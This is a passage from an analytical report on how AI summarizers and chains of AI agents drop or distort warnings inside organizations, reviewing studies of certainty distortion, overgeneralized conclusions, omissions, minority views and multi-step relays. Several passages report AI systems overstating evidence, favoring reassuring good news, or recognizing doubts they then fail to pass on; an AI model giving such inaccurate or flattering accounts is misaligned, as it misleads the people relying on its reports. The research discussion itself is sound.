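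The result depends on what the AI replaces. Two managers would pass the item 64 percent of the time, slightly more often than the AI. If the company keeps all four managers and has the AI summarize what the last one wrote, the item gets through only 25 percent of the time. If it runs the AI and the managers side by side, the item gets through 76 percent of the time, as long as the two routes fail independently.

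Real managers' decisions depend on one another, but this arithmetic treats them as independent. An item that survives the first cut may look important to the next reader, which would make a long chain less destructive than the 41 percent figure implies. Or the first manager may soften an item's wording so much that any later manager would drop the item.

### When filters fail together

Organizations often rely on several channels, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a tenant's complaint, a technician's note and a message from the alarm supplier all warn about the same boiler, and each goes through a filter that passes a weak warning with probability 0.3. If the filters fail independently, the chance that at least one warning gets through is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. If one model filters all three and treats them identically, the chance is 30 percent, the same as with a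 single channel.

Buying the filters from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for models coming from the same company. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, though, so human test-takers would probably also agree more often than chance.

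Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is closer to the case of the three channels. Twenty firms each chose a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. Around 20 percent of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been independent. Some of them may have been poor fits for every firm, since all twenty were hiring for the same job description.

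*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. This measure exaggerates how alike the models are, because two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, people's errors across five subject areas followed much the same pattern as the models' errors. Five areas are too few to prove much, but if models inherit human blind spots from their training text, running an AI alongside the managers would rescue fewer warnings than the 76 percent calculated above.

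The models in both studies are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if the trend Kim and colleagues found has continued, a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes are shared across models. Neither study measured warnings left out of summaries, so 30 and 66 percent are best treated as the ends of a range.

### Why AI might hide more

Bureaucracies and AI systems both make a complicated world manageable by discarding most of it. A form reduces a tenant's letter to a category and a date, and a language model reduces it to a sentence. The form's categories are printed on it, so anyone can see that it has no box for fumes, and a clerk can note an odd case in the margin. A language model can mention fumes without having a category for them, but nobody can look up in advance which details it will drop, so the losses are hard to correct for.

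The argument that AI creates new structural secrecy rests on three premises: AI summarizers tend to keep typical information and drop the unusual, many units use the same model, and fluent summaries make omissions hard to notice. If all three hold, a company that adopts AI summaries will lose unusual warnings in every department at once, and its managers will have little reason to suspect the loss.

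The premise that these models favor the typical rests on how developers train them. The aim is to do well on average over a huge amount of text, which can mean doing worse on rare cases in order to do better on common ones, and weak signals are often rare. But something rare in one company can be common in the training text. A housing director may see one case of flue gas in a whole career, while a model has probably processed thousands of pages about carbon monoxide poisoning and can connect "spillage" with escaping gas where the director thinks of water. The premise is much stronger for hazards that nobody has written about, as with the shuttle's O-rings in 1981. People do badly with those hazards too, and the theory of codes suggests that these are the hazards for which their vocabulary will be vaguest.

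Because of how companies buy software, one model often serves many units. Sharing a model creates new secrecy only if the filters it replaced were more independent, and often they were not. NASA's four levels of review, for instance, were never independent, and a company whose forty buildings all report to one area manager already has a single filter. A shared model also has an advantage, since one correction to its instructions applies to every unit. Correlated errors are most worrying where AI replaces people who worked separately, such as inspectors from different firms.

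A technician's hurried note with a question mark in the margin at least looks incomplete, but an AI summary reads just as smoothly when it has left out the important part. March and Simon describe a recipient who cannot see the evidence and so judges a message by whether it seems valid and coherent, which are the tests fluent text passes most easily. Human summaries can be just as misleading, and the slide about *Columbia*'s foam also had a confident title. Designers can have an AI system attach a source to every sentence and list the documents it did not use, which few managers would do by hand. This would expose a skipped document more reliably than a skipped sentence, because the system can count documents but has to recognize that a sentence matters before it can report leaving it out.

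### Why AI might hide less

The opposing argument is that AI can read everything, translate between specialisms and remove layers, and that it has no career to protect. Each of these would address a cause of lost warnings that Vaughan described at NASA or that theory predicts.

A system that read everything could pool the ten signs, but it can read only what someone recorded and what it has permission to open. Models also use long texts imperfectly, because irrelevant passages distract them and they may miss a fact depending on where it appears. Tran and Kiela show that their guarantee for the single reader no longer holds once this happens, and that a team dividing up the material may then do better. In their tests on questions that required several facts, the single agent still matched or beat the teams at every level of computing effort except the lowest. That is mildly encouraging for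 a system that reads the source directly, though finding facts to answer a question is easier than noticing a danger that nobody has asked about. The director also still has only ten minutes, so if the system reads forty full reports and writes ten bullet points, the bottleneck moves from reading the reports to choosing what to include.

Translation is probably the strongest of the four premises, since language models are very good at explaining one profession's terms to another. They are worse with ordinary-looking words that have a local meaning. "Aircraft" did not seem to need translating in 1994, and neither did "waiver" at NASA. A general model would need the unit's glossary, or many examples of how its people use the word. The difficulty of translating is sometimes useful, because two units use different words for procedures that differ. A smooth translation could hide the difference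 until the units had to work together.

The case for removing layers depends on companies actually removing them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) cautions that reports of AI reducing middle management are not causal evidence that it has done so. If the managers stay and the AI summarizes their summaries, it adds another layer where warnings can be lost. If they go, the company removes a set of filters but also loses people who can gather new evidence and may be able to act on it. The building manager, for example, can ring the technician, and he may have the authority to shut off a boiler without asking anyone.

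Finally, an AI system has no bonus or promotion at stake, but the people who write its source material do, and once they learn that a model reads their reports, they can write for the model. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the central government took grain based on those figures while tens of millions of people starved. An honest summary of the officials' reports would have repeated the exaggeration. AI systems may also have something like a bias toward good news, since developers train them partly on what people rate highly, and people may prefer a reassuring report. A motive to hide bad news leads to concealment, which was not the cause Vaughan identified in the *Challenger* case, so replacing the managers with software would not have removed that cause.

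## Experiments on single AI summaries

Researchers who test a single AI summary can compare it with its source to see exactly what changed. Such tests are therefore the simplest way to check the prediction that models keep what is typical and lose what is unusual or uncertain. Researchers have looked for claims that are more confident or broader in the summary than in the source, and for facts and opinions missing from the summary.

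Only some of these changes hide a danger. If the housing company's technician writes that a boiler "may be leaking exhaust gas" and this becomes "is leaking" in the summary, the summary overstates the evidence, but the director will probably shut off the boiler sooner. If he writes that the flue "appears clear" and this becomes "is clear," the director loses a reason to have someone look again. Both changes remove the technician's doubt, but only the second could contribute to structural secrecy. Most experiments count the two kinds of change together.

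### From "may" to "is"

A radiologist saw extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone on a chest X-ray and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation. When Qwen3, a small open model, paraphrased the report, it attributed the space to COPD. The paraphrase still mentions both the finding and the disease, so a check for missing facts might well miss the error. But a doctor who relied on the paraphrase could start treating the patient for COPD without considering other explanations.

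The example comes from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of certainty distortion, which is a change in how sure a claim sounds after rewriting. The researchers gave five models 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports, half of the latter chosen because they expressed doubt with words such as "suggests." The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as news for *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. Most of the models were small and cheap, such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

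Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each original with its rewritten version, without labels showing which was which, and rated on a five-point scale which sounded more certain. It compared each pair once in each order, and the researchers treated contradictory answers as ties. To check this method, they had 129 people judge 240 of the pairs. The people agreed only weakly, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's judgments correlated at 0.47 with the human average, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual.

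The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human judge, but people differ a good deal about how certain a sentence sounds. In one case the model counted a change from "may be more important" to "can matter more" as a clear gain in certainty, though many readers would not notice the difference. The direction of the results is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

Models changed the level of certainty in 12.5 to 75 percent of rewrites. The lowest share came from GPT-5.4 nano simplifying radiology sentences, and the highest from Claude 4.5 Haiku and a small Gemini model writing news. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, but Llama 3.3 lowered certainty in radiology sentences more often than it raised it.

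Larger models did somewhat better in some families. In news writing, distortion fell from 75 percent with Claude 4.5 Haiku to 56 percent with Claude Opus 4.7. The full GPT-5.4 distorted 46 percent of sentences, about as many as its smallest version, but it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Lowering certainty may be the worse fault in a warning, because it softens a statement such as "the flue is blocked."

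Rewriting one sentence at a time is also an unusual task. When Belem and colleagues had the models rewrite whole documents, certainty changed in 15 to 25 percent of claims from scientific abstracts and 2 to 5 percent of sentences from radiology reports. These figures cover only claims that a program could match between source and output, so they exclude cases where the models dropped both a claim and the doubt expressed about it. The researchers had validated the single-sentence measure against human judgments, but they did not validate this version.

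When Claude 4.5 Haiku repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of radiology sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20 percent after one round to 40 percent after five. With scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of doubt per hundred words, so there were more for paraphrasing to remove. These results may not hold for a chain of different AI systems with different jobs.

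People distort certainty too. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues suggests that the media inflate around 30 percent of scientific findings. Using their own measure, Belem and colleagues found changed certainty in 24 percent of cases in human-written news about the same findings, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the models. But the journalists had not received the same instructions and may have known things that were not in the sentence. The comparison suggests that the models were not just imitating the average science journalist, but it doesn't show how they would compare with a building manager.

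### Possible and definite diagnoses

Doctors' notes are a good test of whether AI summaries preserve doubt, because a "possible" diagnosis may call for another scan while a definite one calls for treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents and used rules to find 9,184 places where a phrase such as "likely" or "cannot exclude" applied to a particular condition. It sorted the phrases into five levels, from a condition certainly absent to one a doctor has only mentioned as something to check. Three models then summarized each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient.

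With plain instructions, the summaries for clinicians mentioned only 50 to 55 percent of the conditions. Of the conditions they mentioned, they kept the original level of certainty for 43 to 46 percent, stated 38 to 42 percent as definite facts, and almost never added doubt. The summaries for patients kept the original level of certainty less often, 34 to 39 percent of the time.

The researchers also tried instructing the models to rely only on the source and keep uncertain statements uncertain. In the clinician summaries, this raised the share of mentioned conditions with the right level of certainty to between 56 and 63 percent. The summaries also mentioned more of the conditions, between 59 and 68 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all conditions that reached the next clinician with the right level of certainty. That share rose from about 23 percent to between 33 and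 42 percent, depending on the model. This is a big improvement for one added instruction, but most of the original information about certainty was still lost. Some of that loss is appropriate, since a summary has to leave things out.

These results look much worse than the 2 to 5 percent that Belem and colleagues found in whole radiology reports, partly because Du and colleagues counted only statements with a marker of certainty. Belem and colleagues' figure covers every matched sentence, including many that express no doubt. Labeling errors also contribute. Two of the researchers with medical backgrounds checked a sample and found that the rules had extracted about 82 percent of the pairs correctly. About a third of the pairs are also firm denials such as "no evidence of," so the benchmark measures more than whether summaries preserve doubt.

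An AI layer may also have to put numbers into words, such as when it reports the output of a risk model. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of a hundred probability estimates for events such as floods and asked them to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger likelihood phrases for higher probabilities, and it always gave the same answer to the same question. Most of the smaller models did much worse, and all nine overstated likelihood on average.

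No model scored above 0.40 on describing certainty. The models used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were. This part of the test may have been unfair, because even the most scattered sets of estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, which would be odd to call "highly uncertain." With a different measure of uncertainty, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. Still, a director who reads "somewhat certain" in every report learns nothing from the phrase, much as the word "catastrophe" had stopped alarming insiders at NASA.

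### Conclusions broader than the evidence

A summary can preserve a claim's certainty but apply the claim to too many cases. The engineers who assessed the foam strike on *Columbia* made this mistake when they relied on tests of far smaller pieces. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this mistake in 4,900 AI summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broader if it moved from the people studied to a whole category of people, from the past tense to the present, or from a description to a recommendation. In one example, researchers found that a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients. DeepSeek described it as "a safe and effective treatment option" for those patients.

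Broad conclusions were significantly more common in the summaries by six of the ten models than in the original abstracts. When the models were simply asked to summarize 100 medical abstracts, broad conclusions appeared in 69 more of Llama 3.3's summaries than of the abstracts, and in 45 more of ChatGPT-4o's. The Claude models did best, with no increase for Claude 2 and an increase of 20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that was not statistically significant.

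For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. This is a ratio of odds rather than frequencies, so if half of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 83 percent of the AI summaries would have. The experts' summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles themselves, but they are a demanding standard because specialists wrote them for other specialists. The comparison included no Claude models.

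The measure counts a change from past to present tense as a broader claim, but many careful writers would turn "was associated with" into "is associated with" in a summary without meaning to claim more. Some of the broader conclusions also kept hedges such as "may." The study is good evidence that these models generalized more than the experts did, but weaker evidence that readers would have made worse decisions as a result.

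Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was again an exception and improved. The specific instructions in *Possible or Definite?* worked better, perhaps because they told the model what to preserve instead of leaving it to determine what counts as inaccurate. Results also conflict on whether to reduce the randomness in the models' choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found much less overgeneralization when they turned most of it off, but in Belem and colleagues' tests removing it increased certainty distortion.

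Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's study on models from 2026. The closest work, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), tested newer systems on the harder job of writing a report from many sources. For each main claim, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for evidence against it. A third model then scored how far the claim went beyond the evidence. One system wrote that a method of training AI across institutions "strictly" preserved privacy, although according to its sources, privacy attacks remained possible.

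OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol materially overstated 25 to 27 percent of its claims, depending on the set of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 45 to 54 percent, and Google's Gemini Deep Research for 85 to 93 percent. Claude's advantage in the earlier study did not carry over to this task. The scoring is somewhat harsh, since a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of a sample of the scoring model's flags. The study also had no human-written reports for comparison, and people who write literature reviews overstate things too.

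Much of the overstatement arose because Claude Sonnet 5 did not read its sources. It opened only 2 percent of the pages it cited and relied on search results for the rest, so it never saw many of the qualifications. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of materially overstated claims fell from 61 to 25 percent. Neither change alone reduced the share nearly as much. A company that wants cautious summaries would therefore have to check which sources its system opens as well as the instructions it receives.

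Newer models can often identify a doubt that they don't pass on. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) used 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 percent of them to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8 percent of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made better judgments but had larger gaps between what they judged and what they reported. *Possible or Definite?* reports a similar result. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 78 percent of uncertain phrases correctly when that was its only task.

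This is good news for designers, because it suggests that the information is available and is lost when the model writes its answer. Zyskind had the system make its judgment and check the cited papers in separate steps, then built the answer from the results. The share of Astra's answers that clearly stated a question was open rose from 8 to 95 percent. In the housing company, the equivalent would be a program that listed every doubt in the technician's page and then checked the summary against the list. It would help only with doubts the technician had written down.

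### What summaries leave out

Omissions are harder to count than distortions because a good summary omits most of its source. Researchers have to judge which omitted details the reader needed, and their judgments differ. Rates vary widely even for invented content, which is easier to define. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summarizing, cites published rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. This range probably reflects differences in definitions and tasks as well as in models.

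Doctors arranging to transfer a heart attack patient between hospitals talk by telephone, and the receiving team needs to know what they said. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters compared AI summaries of 31 such calls with the conversations. They described more omissions than factual errors. The omissions included laboratory results and relevant history that the receiving team could have used, though the raters also praised the summaries for leaving out unimportant talk. Several times, a summary reported that a drug had been given when the doctor had said only that it was ready or under consideration. That error could lead the receiving team to withhold a drug that the patient had never received.

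*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, found that 20 AI summaries, or 6.8 percent, scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Half of the 20 lacked the course of the illness and a quarter lacked the diagnosis. A doctor would notice a missing diagnosis and look it up. Omissions that leave no visible gap are more dangerous. If a summary of an otherwise routine boiler service left out a sentence about soot, the reader would see no sign that anything was missing.

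Averages can also hide the omissions that matter most for safety, such as the loss of the one warning in a year that would have prevented a death. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries that two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote for 100 emergency visits. The models were liable to leave out clinically relevant information, but the individual errors had low potential for harm on average.

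Outside medicine, *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) used an AI evaluator to compare summaries with lists of the points covered in each meeting. The evaluator found 2,200 missing points. It classified only 131 of nearly 10,000 inaccurate claims as changes in certainty, and most of the others as unsupported or invented content. Certainty distortion may be rare in meeting summaries, or the evaluator may have missed it, since checking whether a fact appears in the source may not catch a fact that has lost its "probably." In *Possible or Definite?*, a standard score for similarity of meaning was around 82 percent in every condition, despite large differences in how much doubt survived.

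### Minority opinions

In a large set of comments, only one person may raise a warning. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarized public opinion on ten questions. For the questions on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. A smaller model, trained on thousands of human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

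The summaries scored lower at representing people who considered themselves a minority, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead used software to identify unusual opinions, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance variation in small groups doesn't explain the gaps. The gaps are modest, however, and the scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48. Even a fair summary would give less space to a view that fewer people hold.

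The two methods of finding minorities, by rarity and by whether people considered themselves a minority, picked out largely different people. The second group often wrote tentatively, for example that they were "not sure" and wanted more data. The researchers suggest that a summarizer can more easily overlook such writing. If so, a worried technician who hedges has two disadvantages, because his observation is unusual and he expresses it weakly.

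One remedy is to have the model count how often each opinion occurs before it writes the summary. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), earlier research found that this improved coverage of minority views in larger models but worked less consistently in smaller ones. Counting helps with a view that 10 percent of people hold, but it does little for a warning that appears once in three hundred comments, because the summarizer would have to include it for its seriousness rather than its frequency.

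Models that look equally accurate can also describe the same comments very differently. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods stores must stock if they accept food assistance benefits. All four correctly identified support or opposition about 93 to 96 percent of the time. But the average number of themes they found ranged from 137 to 237 across models, and different models' lists shared very few labels, partly because the models worded the same ideas differently.

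When the researchers gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up, the deepest disagreements disappeared. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed them without resolving them. A human annotator also labeled 40 of the comments and, after seeing the models' labels, often revised a label to one that no model had suggested. A second person might have found other themes, so this is weak evidence that people see more than models do. It does suggest that an agency can miss an argument made in the comments because it chose one model over another, and that the accuracy figures would not show the omission.

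### Would a person have done better?

Few of these experiments compare AI summaries with a person's summaries of the same material. Medicine has the most comparisons, and AI and clinicians perform fairly similarly in them. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored higher than AI notes for completeness (4.16 against 4.00 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06). In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used 70 simulated patient records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They preferred the AI summary in 25 cases, often because it had not left out important information.

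AI did better still when it could listen to the whole appointment. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes and found the AI notes more thorough (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly less accurate. A doctor who writes notes after seeing a patient relies partly on memory. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* observes that missing data is particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation. If the alternative is a tired person writing from memory, an AI layer may well reduce the number of lost warnings.

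Some comparisons of human and AI summaries are much less useful than they look. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports unsupported content in 40.6 percent of human-written summaries and 9.6 percent of AI ones. But the people were explaining cancer research to the public, while the AI was summarizing a different collection of cancer research documents for scientists. The human writers probably added background to help their readers, which the measure counted as unsupported.

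The fairly even medical ratings seem to conflict with the large gap that Peters and Chin-Yee found between AI and expert writers. One likely reason is that raters judge whether a summary is complete and useful overall, and can easily miss a small change in scope. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers associated an "absence of errors and omissions" with summaries they suspected AI had written, and expected human ones to have bad grammar and choppy prose. Reviewers can easily see that a summary is polished, but they have to check the source to find an omission.

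These experiments are best at establishing the first two of the five conditions for a clear case of AI structural secrecy, because researchers can show that the source contained certain information and that the AI dropped or changed it. That information was seldom a warning, however. Most of the experiments also meet the third condition, ordinary operation, because they used plain requests that an office worker might make. They cannot meet the fourth, because nobody with the authority to act was waiting for the summary.

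Testing the fifth condition, that a person would have passed the warning on, requires comparing which warnings people and models keep, as well as how many. Researchers could plant warnings in forty inspection reports, have building managers and a model summarize the reports under the same word limit, and record which warnings each kept. Even if both kept 60 percent, the records would show whether the model had lost warnings that the managers kept.

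## Experiments on reports passed through several AI systems

In a large company, a technician's report may go through several AI systems before anyone with authority reads it. One program writes up the inspection, another summarizes the week's reports for the building, and a third condenses the summaries for forty buildings into a page for the director. Small losses of information at each step could add up, or nearly all the loss could happen at the first step.

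Researchers study how reports change as they pass through several AI systems by setting up relays, in which each system sees only the message written by the one before it, as in the children's game of telephone. Psychologists have run similar experiments on people since the 1930s. With AI systems, researchers can save every intermediate message, repeat a relay a hundred times, and change one instruction while holding everything else fixed. The results seem contradictory at first, because nearly all the information reaches the end of some relays and most of it is lost in others.

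### Copying a list of facts

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. A short work briefing passed through a chain of six AI systems, each of which had to restate in full the version it received. The briefing contained twelve facts, such as who owned a task, how many days remained or which step was forbidden. The systems wrote in free prose, in prose with an instruction to keep every fact and number exact, or in one of three structured formats. A strong model then answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

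When a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, relayed the briefings, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived all six steps in every format. The worst format lost about one fact in every three briefings, and prose with the instruction to be exact lost none. With a weak model of 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card, between 61 and 82 percent of the facts survived.

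The weak model's results matter because companies save money by giving routine handoffs to small models. This model lost a fifth of the facts at the first step when it had to sort prose into a fixed form with six headings, such as "quantities" and "prohibitions." Over the next five steps it lost only about 5 percentage points more with the form, compared with 22 in free prose. Forms therefore preserve information once it is in them, but someone has to choose the headings before knowing what the next hazard will be.

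Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. Halfway through the weak model's chains, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one. Three steps later, the wrong name remained in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the right name survived in unaltered chains. The error did no detectable harm to the other eleven facts. No model could have corrected the name from the message, because nothing else in it contradicted the error. If a technician marks the wrong boiler as repaired, a more faithful relay makes that mistake more likely to reach the director.

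### Choosing what matters

*Lost Before Translation* used a slightly different instruction and got a very different result. Each system had to "share the important parts" of a message with the next, through 100 steps, and every system ran on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. The researchers marked 26 pieces of information in one of the texts, a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, 8.8 of them remained, and the article shrank to about 50 words.

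No company would use a hundred steps, but most of the loss came in the first twenty. In the article, a councilman who voted against the plan calls the timeline unrealistic and the budget "likely to increase," and he points to an earlier project that ran 40 percent over. Nearly all of his warning consists of claims, hedges, quotations and percentages, the categories that disappeared fastest. About half of the claims and hedges were gone after a single rewrite, while the city's name survived in every chain. Someone reading the final version would know that Riverside was renovating libraries, but probably not that anybody had doubted the budget.

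The researchers also relayed four arguments about a housing proposal and four about a campus speaker. When the arguments on an issue were relayed together in one text, the ones that people tend to find persuasive survived better. The others were valid but, like many weak signals, needed a longer chain of reasoning or came less readily to mind. This disadvantage mostly vanished when each argument was relayed alone. Being relayed together lowered the survival rate of the less persuasive arguments by 15 percentage points and that of the more persuasive ones by 3, although with only eight arguments that difference could be chance. A worrying sentence may therefore survive better in a message of its own than in a weekly report full of familiar matters.

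The certainty expressed in the texts also changed. Ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, but after 100 steps all ten had moved to around 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The confident versions lost as much as 2.6 points, whereas Belem and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing mostly raised certainty. A technician's warning that "this will kill someone" might therefore be toned down, while another's "possibly" might become firmer.

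In a similar test with posts about a career change, one of the more emotional versions fell from 5.1 to 1.5 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, ending lower than a version that started out only moderately emotional. An AI model did the scoring, and excitement about a new job may not fade in the same way as alarm about a boiler. Still, the result suggests that writing a warning more forcefully may not make it more forceful after several AI systems have passed it on.

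### Judging instead of copying

Fernandez (2026) used a chain of three AI systems in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*. The Collector writes a neutral report of a political claim, and the Evaluator critically assesses that report. The Decider sees only the assessment and rates how true the claim is.

To find out where distinctions disappeared, Fernandez turned every text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. He averaged the lists for each level of truth and measured the distances between the averages. If the distance shrinks, texts about false claims and texts about mostly true ones have become harder to tell apart. The Collector left the average distance almost unchanged, at 0.1484 compared with 0.1480 in the original claims. The Evaluator reduced it by about 10 percent, to 0.1328.

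The final ratings clustered in the middle of the scale. Fernandez put 500 claims, spread evenly over five levels of truth, through the chain, and the Decider rated 63 percent of them half-true and 29 percent barely true. With 50 synthetic emergency-room cases, the Evaluator reduced the distances by 9 percent, and the ratings again drifted toward the moderate levels. This drift is dangerous for warnings because it makes an urgent case look like an average one.

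The Evaluator's instructions strongly affected the results. When the Evaluator weighed points for and against each claim, the distances shrank by 28 percent, more than they did under the critical instruction. When it looked for reasons to believe the claim, the distances grew, but the ratings shifted toward "mostly true." A company that asks an AI reviewer to report what is going well might see a similar shift.

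These are modest results from small samples and old models. A 10 percent change in distance seems too small to explain such heavy bunching, and the Decider also favored one rating, "false," when there was no Evaluator. Fernandez first reported a 42 percent reduction for the political claims, but corrected the figure after finding that he had used Italian instructions with English data.

Zeng gives much the same explanation for earlier reports of relays failing. Mohamed and colleagues showed in 2025 that repeated machine translation progressively distorts a text. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), which Zeng also cites, describes an experiment in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages. Zeng argues that each stage in those chains had to transform its input, whereas a strong model that only has to pass a message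 on can do so almost perfectly.

Zeng had the strong model begin each step by working out which part of the briefing was most urgent. This made almost no difference to the facts that survived. The result doesn't conflict with Fernandez's, because a program deleted the analysis before the next system saw the message, while in Fernandez's chain the analysis was the message.

### Does accuracy depend on asking for it?

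Zeng's systems were instructed to reissue everything, so the experiment may have measured how well they followed instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that simulate human societies with AI agents, raises this objection to the whole field. The AI models that helped with the audit judged that about half of the studies' instructions steered the agents unnecessarily. One of the studies was a telephone game in which fifteen agents were told to pass a message on "as accurately as possible." When the auditors removed those words, the message drifted from the original significantly faster.

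The auditors also told some agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The estimated difference between these agents and those given no instruction about accuracy was four times as large as the one between the uninstructed agents and the accurate ones, but it was very imprecise and not statistically significant.

The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know how AI agents behave when left alone, but it is closer to good news for a company, because a sentence is easy to add to an instruction. However, companies usually tell their AI layers to shorten reports, and Zeng's instruction worked because the systems had room to repeat all twelve facts. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked for summaries without inaccuracies, most models' conclusions became broader instead. Copying every fact is least practical at the top of a reporting chain, where a director has ten minutes for forty buildings.

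A company could have the AI systems in the chain copy certain sentences word for word, such as anything a technician marks as a hazard, and summarize the rest. This would protect the warnings that someone had recognized as warnings.

### Notes written from notes

In all these relays, the first message contained everything worth knowing. But people often report real problems up the hierarchy before anyone understands them. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested how well AI systems pass on something they are still working out.

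Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps can be off, dim, bright or blinking, and their states show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has made one other move in between. Otherwise everything soon stops. The player is told none of this. Each attempt, which Liu calls a life, earns up to five marks.

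The model that Liu used to check the games reached the goal in 0.6 percent of lives with no information and in 95.8 percent with a note from the designer. The note never exceeded 300 characters, so the rules fit in a short message that a player can use.

Liu then compared one system that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight systems that played one life each. Every player in the chain received a note of at most 300 characters, played, and wrote a new note based on the old one and its own experience. The layout changed each time, so only general rules were worth passing on. All six models learned less in the chain, which lost between 19 percent (GPT-6 Astra) and 48 percent (GPT-5.6 Luna) of what each model gained from remembering its whole history. After eight lives, most of the chains had progressed about as far as a single player had after four.

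Two variations show where the loss came from. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in lives five to eight, on the ten games where its chain fell furthest behind:

| What each player had from earlier lives | What the note's writer could read | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The records of every life so far | 3.47 |
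| The full records | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory | No note | 4.24 |

A newcomer with the full records did as well as a player who had been there throughout, so changing the player did not lower the score. Summarizing the records in 300 characters lowered it by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82 marks, or 70 percent of the total loss. That share was 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra but only 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, because Terra also summarized the full records badly.

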